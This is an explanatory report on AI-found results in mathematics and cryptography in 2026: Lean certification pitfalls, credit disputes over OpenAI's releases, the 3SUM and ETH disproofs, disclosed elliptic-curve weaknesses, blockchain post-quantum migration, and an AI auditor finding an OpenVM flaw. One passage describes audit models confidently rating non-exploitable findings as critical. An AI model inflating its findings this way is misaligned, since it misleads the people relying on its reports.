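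Even if all of this goes well, the certificate can be for the wrong theorem. Suppose somebody formalizes the unit distance problem and forgets to say that the points must be distinct. Then you can put 50 points on one spot and 50 on another spot one unit away, and get 2,500 unit-distance pairs from 100 points. In general this gives n²/4 pairs, which would "disprove" Erdős's conjecture in a line or two. Lean would rightly accept the proof because the statement as written is true, but Erdős's conjecture is about distinct points, so the proof would not refute it.

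Lean's own conventions can cause similar accidents. With the natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean gives 3 − 5 the value 0, and it also gives 0 for division by zero. These conventions are convenient, but they may change the meaning of a formula copied from a paper.

Somebody who knows the problem therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* likewise separates what the certificate guarantees from what a human reader must check. Reading the statement and definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof. The October theorem on the zeta function has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Leech and colleagues thought this left little room for rigging, and they link to an independent replication.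 A problem that needs concepts missing from Mathlib is harder to check, since each new definition could contain a mistake. Proofs about contract code also depend on the formal statement and definitions being right.

### Corrections to the October results

The 42% figure for complete certificates is a share of manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, reports 300 formalized main results out of 719 manuscripts. People could check the remaining manuscripts, more than 400, only by reading them. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the certified results still needed some human work.

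By 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. Two days later, Leech and colleagues counted fourteen repaired proofs and said that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Together, the withdrawals and repairs affected about one manuscript in forty. That fraction is not an estimate of the true error rate, because specialists had read only a small part of the release in four days.

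An error can also spread from one manuscript to another. The 62-page proof of the October result on equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed by 10 October. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem on the zeta function. Certificates help most with papers that others build on.

OpenAI promised on 6 October to add more formalizations as it obtained them, and its repository keeps a public history of changes, so the counts above describe the first few days. The larger change came on 26 October, when the company published its next results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "raw research data", a much more modest description than finished papers.

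### Readability, credit and access

Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favorite problems in the October release and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". She also asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. The colleague's complaint is better evidence, because an older model may be wrong about a newer model's proof. Neither response proves that a theorem is false, but a proof that experts cannot follow is very hard to check without a certificate.

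The May proof had been much easier to check. Shankar thought it was well written, and the shortened version took only a few pages. Victor Wang, another commentator, said this made checking go smoothly and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer argument. In October there were hundreds of papers, and Lee points out that referees can need years to check a single long one.

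OpenAI responded on 6 October by promising better explanations, citations and presentation in future releases. On 26 October it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the new results. Those experts recommended a different way of releasing each of the three discoveries. This is a real change from putting everything in one repository at once, but it does not make the earlier papers easier to read.

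Сизов (2026) covers the dispute in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. He writes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had first of all asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their private models. OpenAI did not follow this advice. Its announcement defends such tests as important for developing tools that advance mathematics and other sciences.

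The complaints about credit began with the May result. Wood noted that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related work, including ideas that Alon and colleagues trace to Ellenberg and Venkatesh and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. She said readers would have assumed that a human author had found those ideas independently. Readers can't assume that about a model that has, in some sense, seen all the earlier literature.

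In August the dispute became harsher. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his work. In a proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space, OpenAI presented as new an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator. Another result, about whether simpler groups can always approximate a given group in a certain way, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper on that second result, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and later corrected this wording.

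OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time in three dimensions. In September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used ideas from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the wider concern as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The same concern applies in security, where an auditor might describe an unrepaired flaw to a chatbot.

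OpenAI's October repository came with rules for citations and revisions, which give people a way to ask for missing credit. The company says that by default it does not train its models on data that researchers share through its academic program. This addresses only part of the privacy concern, because it does not establish who else can see the data.

Another problem is that outsiders cannot use the model. Marcus wrote that OpenAI's description of its October procedure would never pass peer review, because it gave no details of the model's architecture or training. He also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate. Wood had written in May that one success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

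OpenAI changed this practice in October, when it published the number of problems attempted. Its figures do not separate failures where the model gave up from those where it produced a convincing but false proof. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model to check a signature scheme or a smart contract would need to know how often each happens.

In October, OpenAI promised to work towards releasing the internal model behind its results. On 16 November, it expanded its academic program to offer as many as 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each new grant covers one researcher and up to two collaborators. The offer includes what OpenAI calls its frontier models, but does not commit OpenAI to providing the internal model.

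## Hardness assumptions, digital signatures and wallets

No one has proved that Bob's private key is hard to recover, so nobody can write a Lean certificate for its safety as they could for a proven theorem. Cryptographers instead count the steps the best published attack would take and choose keys long enough that carrying out that many steps is impractical. A mathematical discovery endangers Bob's wallet only if it reduces the number of steps enough to make an attack practical.

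### Why a public key does not reveal the private key

Bitcoin and Ethereum both sign payments with the curve y² = x³ + 7, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a 78-digit prime. You can follow the process by hand if you replace that prime with 43. The curve then has 31 points, including an extra one that acts as zero. Let the standard point G be (2, 12), which lies on the curve because 12² and 2³ + 7 both leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 43.

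Suppose Bob's private key is 20. His wallet doubles G four times and gets (7, 7), (21, 18), (32, 40) and (38, 22), which are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times G. It then adds the points for 4 and 16 to get Bob's public key, (40, 18). A thief who sees (40, 18) could keep adding G until that point comes up, but this takes 19 additions, whereas Bob's wallet needed five. The coordinates don't help the thief either, because they show no visible pattern as the multiple grows.

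A thief could easily do nineteen additions, but each extra binary digit in the key doubles the thief's work and adds at most two additions to Bob's. For a 256-bit key, Bob's wallet needs at most about 510 additions, while a thief who tried every multiple would need up to about 2²⁵⁶.

### How cryptographers count key strength

The thief can find the private key in far fewer steps by making a table. On the toy curve, he lists G, 2G and so on up to 6G. He then keeps subtracting 6G from Bob's public key until he reaches a point in the table. The third subtraction gives (7, 7), which is 2G in the table, so the private key is 3 × 6 + 2 = 20. This takes eight steps instead of 19.

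In general, the table and the subtractions each take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, which is 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve. Nobody could store a table that large, but a method from the 1970s takes a similar number of steps and needs almost no memory. No published general method does substantially better on a well-chosen curve, so cryptographers say a 256-bit curve has 128 bits of strength. A machine that did a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years to do 2¹²⁸ steps.

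Key length is a poor guide to strength across different schemes. RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of strength, because known factoring methods are much faster than a square-root search.

Cryptographers also call a scheme "broken" more readily than other people do. If someone found a way to recover keys on a 256-bit curve in 2¹²⁰ steps, many cryptographers would call the curve broken because it no longer had the strength its designers promised. But the machine in the last example would still need about 42 billion years to recover each key. So a report that a scheme is broken isn't enough to conclude that anyone can steal the funds it protects.

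### What the 3SUM result changed

Two of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science were disproved in October 2026, but neither result gives anyone a way to forge Bob's signature. One was the 3SUM hypothesis, disproved early in the month. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. For example, the list −8, −3, 1, 4, 7 contains −8, 1 and 7, which add up to zero.

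Checking every triple takes about n³/6 steps, but a simple method takes about n². It sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it, starting with the smallest and the largest. If the total is too low, it replaces the smaller of the two with the next number up. If the total is too high, it replaces the larger with the next number down. This takes at most about n steps for each number. The hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount.

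*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992, and the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal model at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The result appeared in the same week as OpenAI's release but is not part of it.

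Ignoring constant factors, the old method takes about 1.7% more steps than the new one on a list of a billion numbers. Those factors could easily cancel the gain. Even without them, the new method would not halve the work until the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The result matters a great deal to theorists, many of whom had shown that some other problem, such as deciding whether one polygon fits inside another, must be slow to solve if 3SUM is. Those arguments are still valid, but they assume something false about 3SUM. The exponent may fall further. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared within the month, so others have already begun to work with the method.

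But no lower exponent for 3SUM would endanger Bob's key. Signatures need a problem that takes the honest user a few hundred steps and a thief an astronomical number. 3SUM is too easy for that, since a laptop can already solve it for a million numbers in around 10¹² steps.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis result changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to cryptography because it concerns a problem whose difficulty seems to grow exponentially with size. It is usually abbreviated ETH, which is also the symbol for ether, so a headline about ETH falling may refer to the hypothesis and not to the price of ether. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

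许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, uses switches to explain the problem. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, such as "A on, B off or C on", and you satisfy the rule if at least one switch is in its listed position. The problem is to determine whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

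Some methods were already faster than trying every setting, but their worst-case running times still grew exponentially. The hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed δ > 0, no method can solve every puzzle with n switches in about 2^(δn) steps. OpenAI's model disproved this with a method that, for every δ > 0, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough. The method also counts the settings that satisfy the rules, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. According to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, Anthropic's model reached the disproof independently.

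In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the method does anything other than try every setting. The version in the main text starts to save work at 2^(10¹⁰) switches. A version in an appendix does so at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, both versions just try every setting. Szeider also provided a short program that reproduces these thresholds.

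You could write the search for Bob's private key as a puzzle of this kind. Some switches would represent the digits of the key, and the rest would represent every intermediate step in computing the public key. Suppose this took 100 million switches. A method for such puzzles would then have to run in fewer than 2^(n/781,250) steps to beat the ordinary attack, which takes 2^128 steps. The October method would be far slower, because at that size it would try all 2^100,000,000 settings.

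*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the disproof does not establish that P equals NP. If P did equal NP, a computer could solve every puzzle whose solutions it can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size. That would be much more worrying for cryptography, although the power could still be too large for the method to be useful.

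Theorists are still working through the disproof. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand and check it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis it disproves. They worked without pay or a confidentiality agreement, 许 reports, and Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. The group rewrote it before publication and plans an online review meeting by the end of the year. A better understanding may well lead to methods that save work on smaller puzzles, so the thresholds apply only to the published method.

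### Worst cases and random keys

Both hypotheses are about worst cases. A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on at least some inputs, even if most inputs are easy. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, so half the time you can find a factor of a random number by looking at its last digit. RSA is secure only because its users choose hard inputs, which they make by multiplying two large primes.

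Bob's wallet picks its key at random, so worst-case hardness is not enough to protect him. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not show whether his key was safe, and a proof would not have either.

A method that recovered the private key for only 1% of the public keys on an elliptic curve could be used to recover the rest. If Bob's public key were not in that 1%, a thief could add a random multiple of G to it and try the method on the result. On the toy curve, adding 5G to Bob's 20G gives 25G. If the method returns 25 for that point, the thief subtracts 5 to get Bob's private key, 20. If it fails, he tries another multiple, and he can expect to succeed after about a hundred attempts.

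All the keys on one curve are therefore about equally hard to recover. This is reassuring while the best attacks remain slow, because Bob won't get an unusually weak key unless his wallet's random numbers are bad. But if somebody finds a fast method that works on even a small share of the keys, every other key on that curve is in danger too. The argument does not carry over to other curves. A method could exploit a special feature of one curve and fail on others, so the names of the affected curves are very important in any report of a weakness.

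### "Bunker mode" and the replies

None of the results that OpenAI published on 6 October lowered the 2¹²⁸ figure, so the alarm was about what a model might find next. Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher, was among the first to suggest a response. In a post that Roberts quoted, he advised holders to "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'" by moving their funds to secret new addresses. He warned that someone might soon crack the signature algorithm but did not say that anyone had.

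A new address helps because an address is a hash of the public key. As long as Bob has only received money at an address, the blockchain shows only the hash, so a thief who could recover private keys from public keys would have no public key to use. Bob's first payment from the address exposes his public key, because anyone can compute it from the signature. Many people use the same Ethereum account for years, and their public keys have been available for almost as long.

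Keeping funds at a new address with an unrevealed public key protects them only until the owner spends from it. Spending reveals the public key, and the transaction then waits in the pool until a validator includes it. An attacker who could recover the private key in that time could send a competing payment with a higher fee. This defense is less useful to validators and administrators of upgradeable contracts because their work requires them to sign regularly.

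Others in the industry told Drake that the move was too drastic for now. Moving funds has its own risks, such as mistyping an address or losing the new key, and for most holders in October these were probably larger than the risk from AI. Markets barely reacted to the news, which Roberts took as a sign there was still some time to prepare.

Haseeb Qureshi, of the investment firm Dragonfly, wrote the best-known reply, "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". He put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. He still wanted blockchains to improve how they make decisions and, for now, to put speed ahead of decentralization. He also proposed requiring an additional signature system that would preserve a bulky copy of everyone's transactions, so that a chain could recover from a catastrophic attack. Roberts wasn't sure whether this would work.

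Drake and Qureshi disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Both want work on new signatures to start early, and a 5% chance of serious trouble is high for systems that hold hundreds of billions of dollars. They differ mainly on whether ordinary holders should act before the network does.

The lack of any large theft since then is weaker evidence for Qureshi's view than it might seem. As Roberts reports, the hosts of the technology show TBPN pointed out that a thief with a working attack would be foolish to take everything at once, because the price of the stolen coins would collapse. Small thefts would pay better, and each would look like an ordinary case of a stolen key.

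In July, Anthropic published AI-found attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature candidate, and on AES, the most widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the blog of the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, explains how outsiders can check each result. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys. The AES result was a subtle speedup, so checking it requires a proof, possibly in Lean, and an expert who can tell whether the formal statement is the right one.

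### The weakness disclosed in December

On 2 December, two months after the October release, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

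Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed their part in it, saying in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

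The joint statement does not name an algorithm, and the description of the discovery as a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography comes from the press. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic had identified it in October and that OpenAI had reproduced much of the result in November. The companies have said they are not publishing exact discovery timelines, so these dates depend on the press report. It is also unclear how "reproduced" fits with the companies' own word, "separately". OpenAI may have known there was something to look for, which would have made its search much easier, as it did for the researchers who repeated the unit distance disproof.

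The companies are also withholding their methods, and there is no public figure for how many steps an attack would take or what it would cost. EconoTimes reports that nobody has identified an affected product or protocol, and that the finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several accounts from others who have tried to fill the gap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him someone had broken P-256, a curve that much of the internet uses, and he added the usual warning about what cryptographers mean by "broken". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, also suspected 256-bit curves, but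 he inferred this only from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out.

These accounts don't quite agree, and only Prince says he was briefed. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1 for payments, not P-256. The two curves have the same key length, but as long as the nature of the weakness is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a problem with P-256 would extend to secp256k1.

According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA tells operators in its guidance to find and remove several methods that are not currently approved for national security systems, including some that are common in cryptocurrencies. The guidance contains no claim that anyone has weakened these methods, so their inclusion does not confirm a weakness.

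After consulting the companies, the agencies wrote that, in their current assessment, the discoveries do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The companies also see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that British officials agreed. None of them gave a technical reason. The published reasons are that few people have access to the findings, that the companies have tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks.

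Those protections depend on nobody else making the same discovery, and the companies expect that someone will. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They also cite the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. If two laboratories did find the weaknesses within weeks of each other, that supports her point.

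Someone may have found them long ago. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew, since it employs many mathematicians and closely guards its codebreaking successes. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

Many security experts thought the public reaction had gone too far. Those who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite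 rare" and had surprised him.

Most academic cryptographers have stayed quiet in public. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Their silence is therefore hard to interpret, and ether holders have little information beyond the official statements.

### The move to post-quantum cryptography

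Governments had begun to replace elliptic curves and RSA before any of this, because a large enough quantum computer could break both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacement standards, mainly ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used to sign messages. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given location seems to be very hard, even for a quantum computer.

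The December discoveries have made the timetable much tighter. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A deadline for national security systems was less than a month away when the NSA issued its warning (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order that President Trump signed in June sets the dates for other US government systems.

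| Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | National security systems, under the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems, with the critical ones earlier |
| 2030 | Key agreement in the US government's most important systems |
| 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | The rest of the US agencies' migration |

Some of these dates may change. Soghoian reports that NIST is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon publish a more aggressive schedule for retiring them. Matishak and Martin write that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change in time.

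The new standards also depend on hardness assumptions, and AI is testing those too. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers who reviewed the results agreed that they posed no threat to cryptography in use, and NIST says it remains confident in its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses behind the December warning are unrelated to this work.

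A network that replaces elliptic curves with lattices might therefore have to replace the lattices later. Prince suggested that "post-AI" would be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum", but nobody has shown that they can resist attacks found by AI. Otto treats agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

### What the move demands of blockchains

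A bank can replace its signature scheme by updating its own computers and its customers' apps. The dates in the table don't bind blockchains, and nobody can order a blockchain's developers, operators and holders to switch to a new scheme.

Signature size is the most obvious technical problem. A signature on Bitcoin or Ethereum is about 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420. For a block with 3,000 signatures, the total would rise from under 0.2 megabytes to more than 7, which exceeds Bitcoin's current block limit. The network would have to accept bigger blocks, process fewer payments, or compress many signatures into one short proof. This last option would also make security depend on the assumptions behind the proof system.

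The hash-based signatures that Ethereum's developers favor don't use lattices. In the simplest kind, Bob's wallet makes 256 pairs of random secrets, hashes all 512 of them, and publishes the hashes as his public key. To sign a transaction, the wallet hashes it to get 256 binary digits. For each digit, it reveals one secret from the matching pair, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the public key. A thief who wanted to sign a different transaction would need secrets that Bob has not revealed, and could get them only by working back from their hashes.

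With 32-byte secrets, such a signature is 8,192 bytes long, and Bob can safely use the key only once. A second signature would reveal both secrets in about half of the pairs, and a thief could combine them to sign something else. Practical schemes bundle many one-time keys under a single short public key, but in some of them the wallet has to remember which keys it has used. If Bob restores such a wallet from an old backup, it may use a key again. Other schemes avoid this problem but have longer signatures. One of them, NIST's hash-based standard SLH-DSA, produces signatures of at least 7,856 bytes.

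Moving everyone to the new scheme takes time, even after it is ready. Bitcoin can process roughly seven payments per second, or about 600,000 a day. If 60 million separate holdings each needed one payment to move, the transfer would take about 100 days, even if Bitcoin processed no other payments. Ethereum is faster, but some of its contracts check elliptic-curve signatures in their own code, for example so that a token holder can approve a payment without sending a transaction. If nobody can upgrade such a contract, it will keep accepting the old signatures after the rest of the network has stopped doing so.

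In one respect, blockchains have an easier problem than other users of cryptography. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means, and new algorithms cannot protect messages that have already been copied. But a thief who recovers Bob's old key from the signature on a past payment gains nothing if Bob has already moved his ether to a new kind of key and no longer uses the old one for anything else.

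Upgrading too quickly is also risky. Soghoian fears a rushed change without the years of planning and testing that went into correcting the dates in old software before the year 2000, and he cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration to show the havoc that network changes can cause. On a blockchain, a mistake in the new signature code could let thieves take money that the old curve was still protecting. Requiring both an old and a new signature on each payment during the transition would reduce this risk, because a thief would have to defeat both, but it would make every transaction even larger.

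Some holders will not move their coins, but others reacted to the government's warning of 2 December. The next day, 50 bitcoins left each of four wallets that nobody had used for almost 17 years and went to safer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Many of the earliest bitcoins sit in records that show the full public key instead of a hash of it, so their owners have the most to gain from moving them, but some of those owners have died or lost their keys. If elliptic-curve signatures fail, the network can either freeze such coins, which takes them from any owner who later returns, or leave them for the first person able to compute the keys.

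## Zero-knowledge proof systems and an error found by AI

Compressing thousands of large signatures into one short proof would save a lot of space in a block, but the network's security would then also depend on the proof system. In 2026, AI found a serious bug in a program that such proofs can depend on. It also helped mathematicians prove theorems about the safety margins of a family of proof systems.

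### Checking a proof instead of a computation

Because every validator reruns every contract call, the network can do no more work than one validator's computer can. With a proof system, a single machine, the prover, does the computation and publishes a statement, such as Y(S, T) = S′ (the transactions T turn the old state S into the new state S′), along with a short proof. Everyone else runs the verifier, a small program that reads the statement and the proof and accepts or rejects them. A rollup uses this method to run its users' transactions away from the main chain, while a contract on Ethereum holds their deposits and checks the proofs.

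Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the transactions, so only the verifier saves work. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial on an Ethereum test network that needed 16 high-end graphics cards. The cards finished each proof well within the 12 seconds between blocks and had produced more than 36,000 proofs by late October. Validators still run the transactions themselves, so a false proof would not yet get a bad block accepted.

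Many of these proofs are short but aren't designed to hide anything, so strictly speaking they are not zero-knowledge. A short proof that anyone can check without questioning the prover is usually called a SNARK.

One common way to make a proof short is to encode the record of a computation in a larger table, so that a false entry in the record changes most of the table. Suppose the record has just two entries, 3 and 5. The prover treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 0 and 1 and extends the line to ten positions, which gives 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 21. If he changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on up to 30, and nine of the ten entries are different. Longer records need curves instead of lines, but one false entry still changes most of the table. These tables are called Reed–Solomon codes, and CDs use them to survive scratches. The verifier can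 therefore look at a few random entries and check that they fit the rules of the computation.

The prover must first publish a hash of the table, so that he cannot change it to suit the questions. No one on a blockchain is available to ask the questions, so the prover computes them from the hash. A dishonest prover can then try false tables in private until the questions miss his errors. If one attempt in a million worked, he would need only about a million attempts. Designers therefore aim for a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success per attempt, which they call 128 bits of soundness.

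### What a dishonest prover could do

If soundness fails on a rollup, the prover can submit a state that gives Bob's 1.2 ETH to the prover, and then withdraw it. The prover doesn't need Bob's signature, because the proof is supposed to show, among other things, that Bob signed.

Privacy applications have a similar weak point. Users of Tornado Cash pay equal amounts into a pool and later withdraw to a new address, with a proof that the withdrawal matches one of the deposits not yet withdrawn. With a false proof, a thief could take somebody else's deposit. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that such applications use. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, and said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were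 safe. Nobody can upgrade the contracts that hold Tornado Cash's pools, so users can't wait for a repair. The warning came four days after the one from the US agencies, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

A weakness in the mathematics affects every application that relies on it, even correctly written ones, while a programming error affects only the people who use that program. Suppose a private payment splits 1.2 ETH into two hidden amounts, and the proof has to show that they add up to 1.2. If the programmer forgets to require that neither amount be negative, a thief can split the money into 5 ETH for himself and −3.8 ETH for an address he will never use. The proof still passes because the two amounts add up to 1.2, so the error is in the program rather than the mathematics.

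### The missing check in OpenVM

OpenVM, the software in the test-network trial, is a virtual machine that can prove it ran a program correctly. One of the libraries it provides for programs, openvm-pairing, checks equations between pairings, which combine two points on elliptic curves into a single number. Programs use these checks to verify certain signatures, or proofs from other systems.

The library used a shortcut, taken from a published theorem, in which the prover supplies some values and the library checks them. The theorem requires one of these values to belong to a restricted set of numbers. The library did not check this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), a public record of the flaw. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) explained that a malicious prover could therefore make any false pairing equation pass.

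The theorem was correct, and so was OpenVM's own proving system. The flaw affected only programs that used the library. A program that relied on the library to check a signature could have accepted a forged one, and OpenVM would then have produced a valid proof that the program had accepted it.

Chaliasos and Pham work at the auditing firm zkSecurity, which had first scanned OpenVM with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 about four months earlier. The team gave the models a simple prompt, and then a set of instructions that its experts maintain. It repeated the scans when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. The models made valid observations about the code and confidently rated several of them critical or high severity, but none of them was exploitable.

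Chaliasos and Pham suspected that the models were dividing up the work badly. In an ordinary cryptography library, a main agent can give each folder to a separate agent and collect the bugs they find. The parts of OpenVM depend on one another much more, and two parts that are each secure can be insecure together. The main agent needs the others to report what each part assumes and what it leaves to the code that calls it. A report that is too short omits the detail that matters, and one that is too long doesn't fit in the main agent's memory.

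The firm then ran its own AI auditor, zkao, which it had designed with this problem in mind. After more than nine and a half hours, zkao returned many findings, including the missing check. The team didn't have time to study them all in depth, so the share of false alarms is unknown. One success also can't show whether zkao found the missing check because of how it organizes the work or because of the methods the firm's experts had built into it.

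People still had to confirm that the flaw was real and exploitable, work out which projects it affected, and report it privately. The first check was quick because zkao had written a detailed report and a small demonstration. OpenVM's developers agreed that the flaw was critical, although the public record rates it 8.7 out of 10, which counts as high. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), the official entry, lists 1.6.0 as the version that fixes it. As far as Chaliasos and Pham know, all of OpenVM's partners have upgraded.

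The official entry lists the source of the discovery as unknown, so the evidence that an AI found the flaw comes from the company that makes the AI, though its account is fairly detailed and includes the earlier failures. The entry also contains a CISA assessment from 11 June, which recorded a demonstration of the flaw but no use of the flaw in attacks.

### Why the safety margins depend on conjectures

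Proofs that use pairings depend on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could break them. Solana, Ethereum and other blockchains are already planning for such machines (Baird, 2026, *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*). The main alternative avoids curves by using only hash functions and large tables like the one above, but the number of entries the verifier has to check depends partly on mathematics that nobody had proved.

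Suppose a quarter of a table's entries are enough to reconstruct the rest. If a false table is guaranteed to be wrong in at least half its entries, each check has at most a 1/2 chance of missing the errors, and 128 checks give 128 bits of soundness. If the guarantee is three quarters of the entries, that chance falls to at most 1/4, and 64 checks give the same soundness with a proof roughly half as long.

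Mathematicians had proved that the guarantees designers need hold up to one half, a limit called the Johnson radius. They conjectured that the guarantees hold almost up to three quarters, a limit called capacity. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains that designers used the conjecture to choose the settings of hash-based SNARKs. A system that made 64 checks on this basis would have 128 bits of soundness if the conjecture was true, but only 64 bits of proven soundness.

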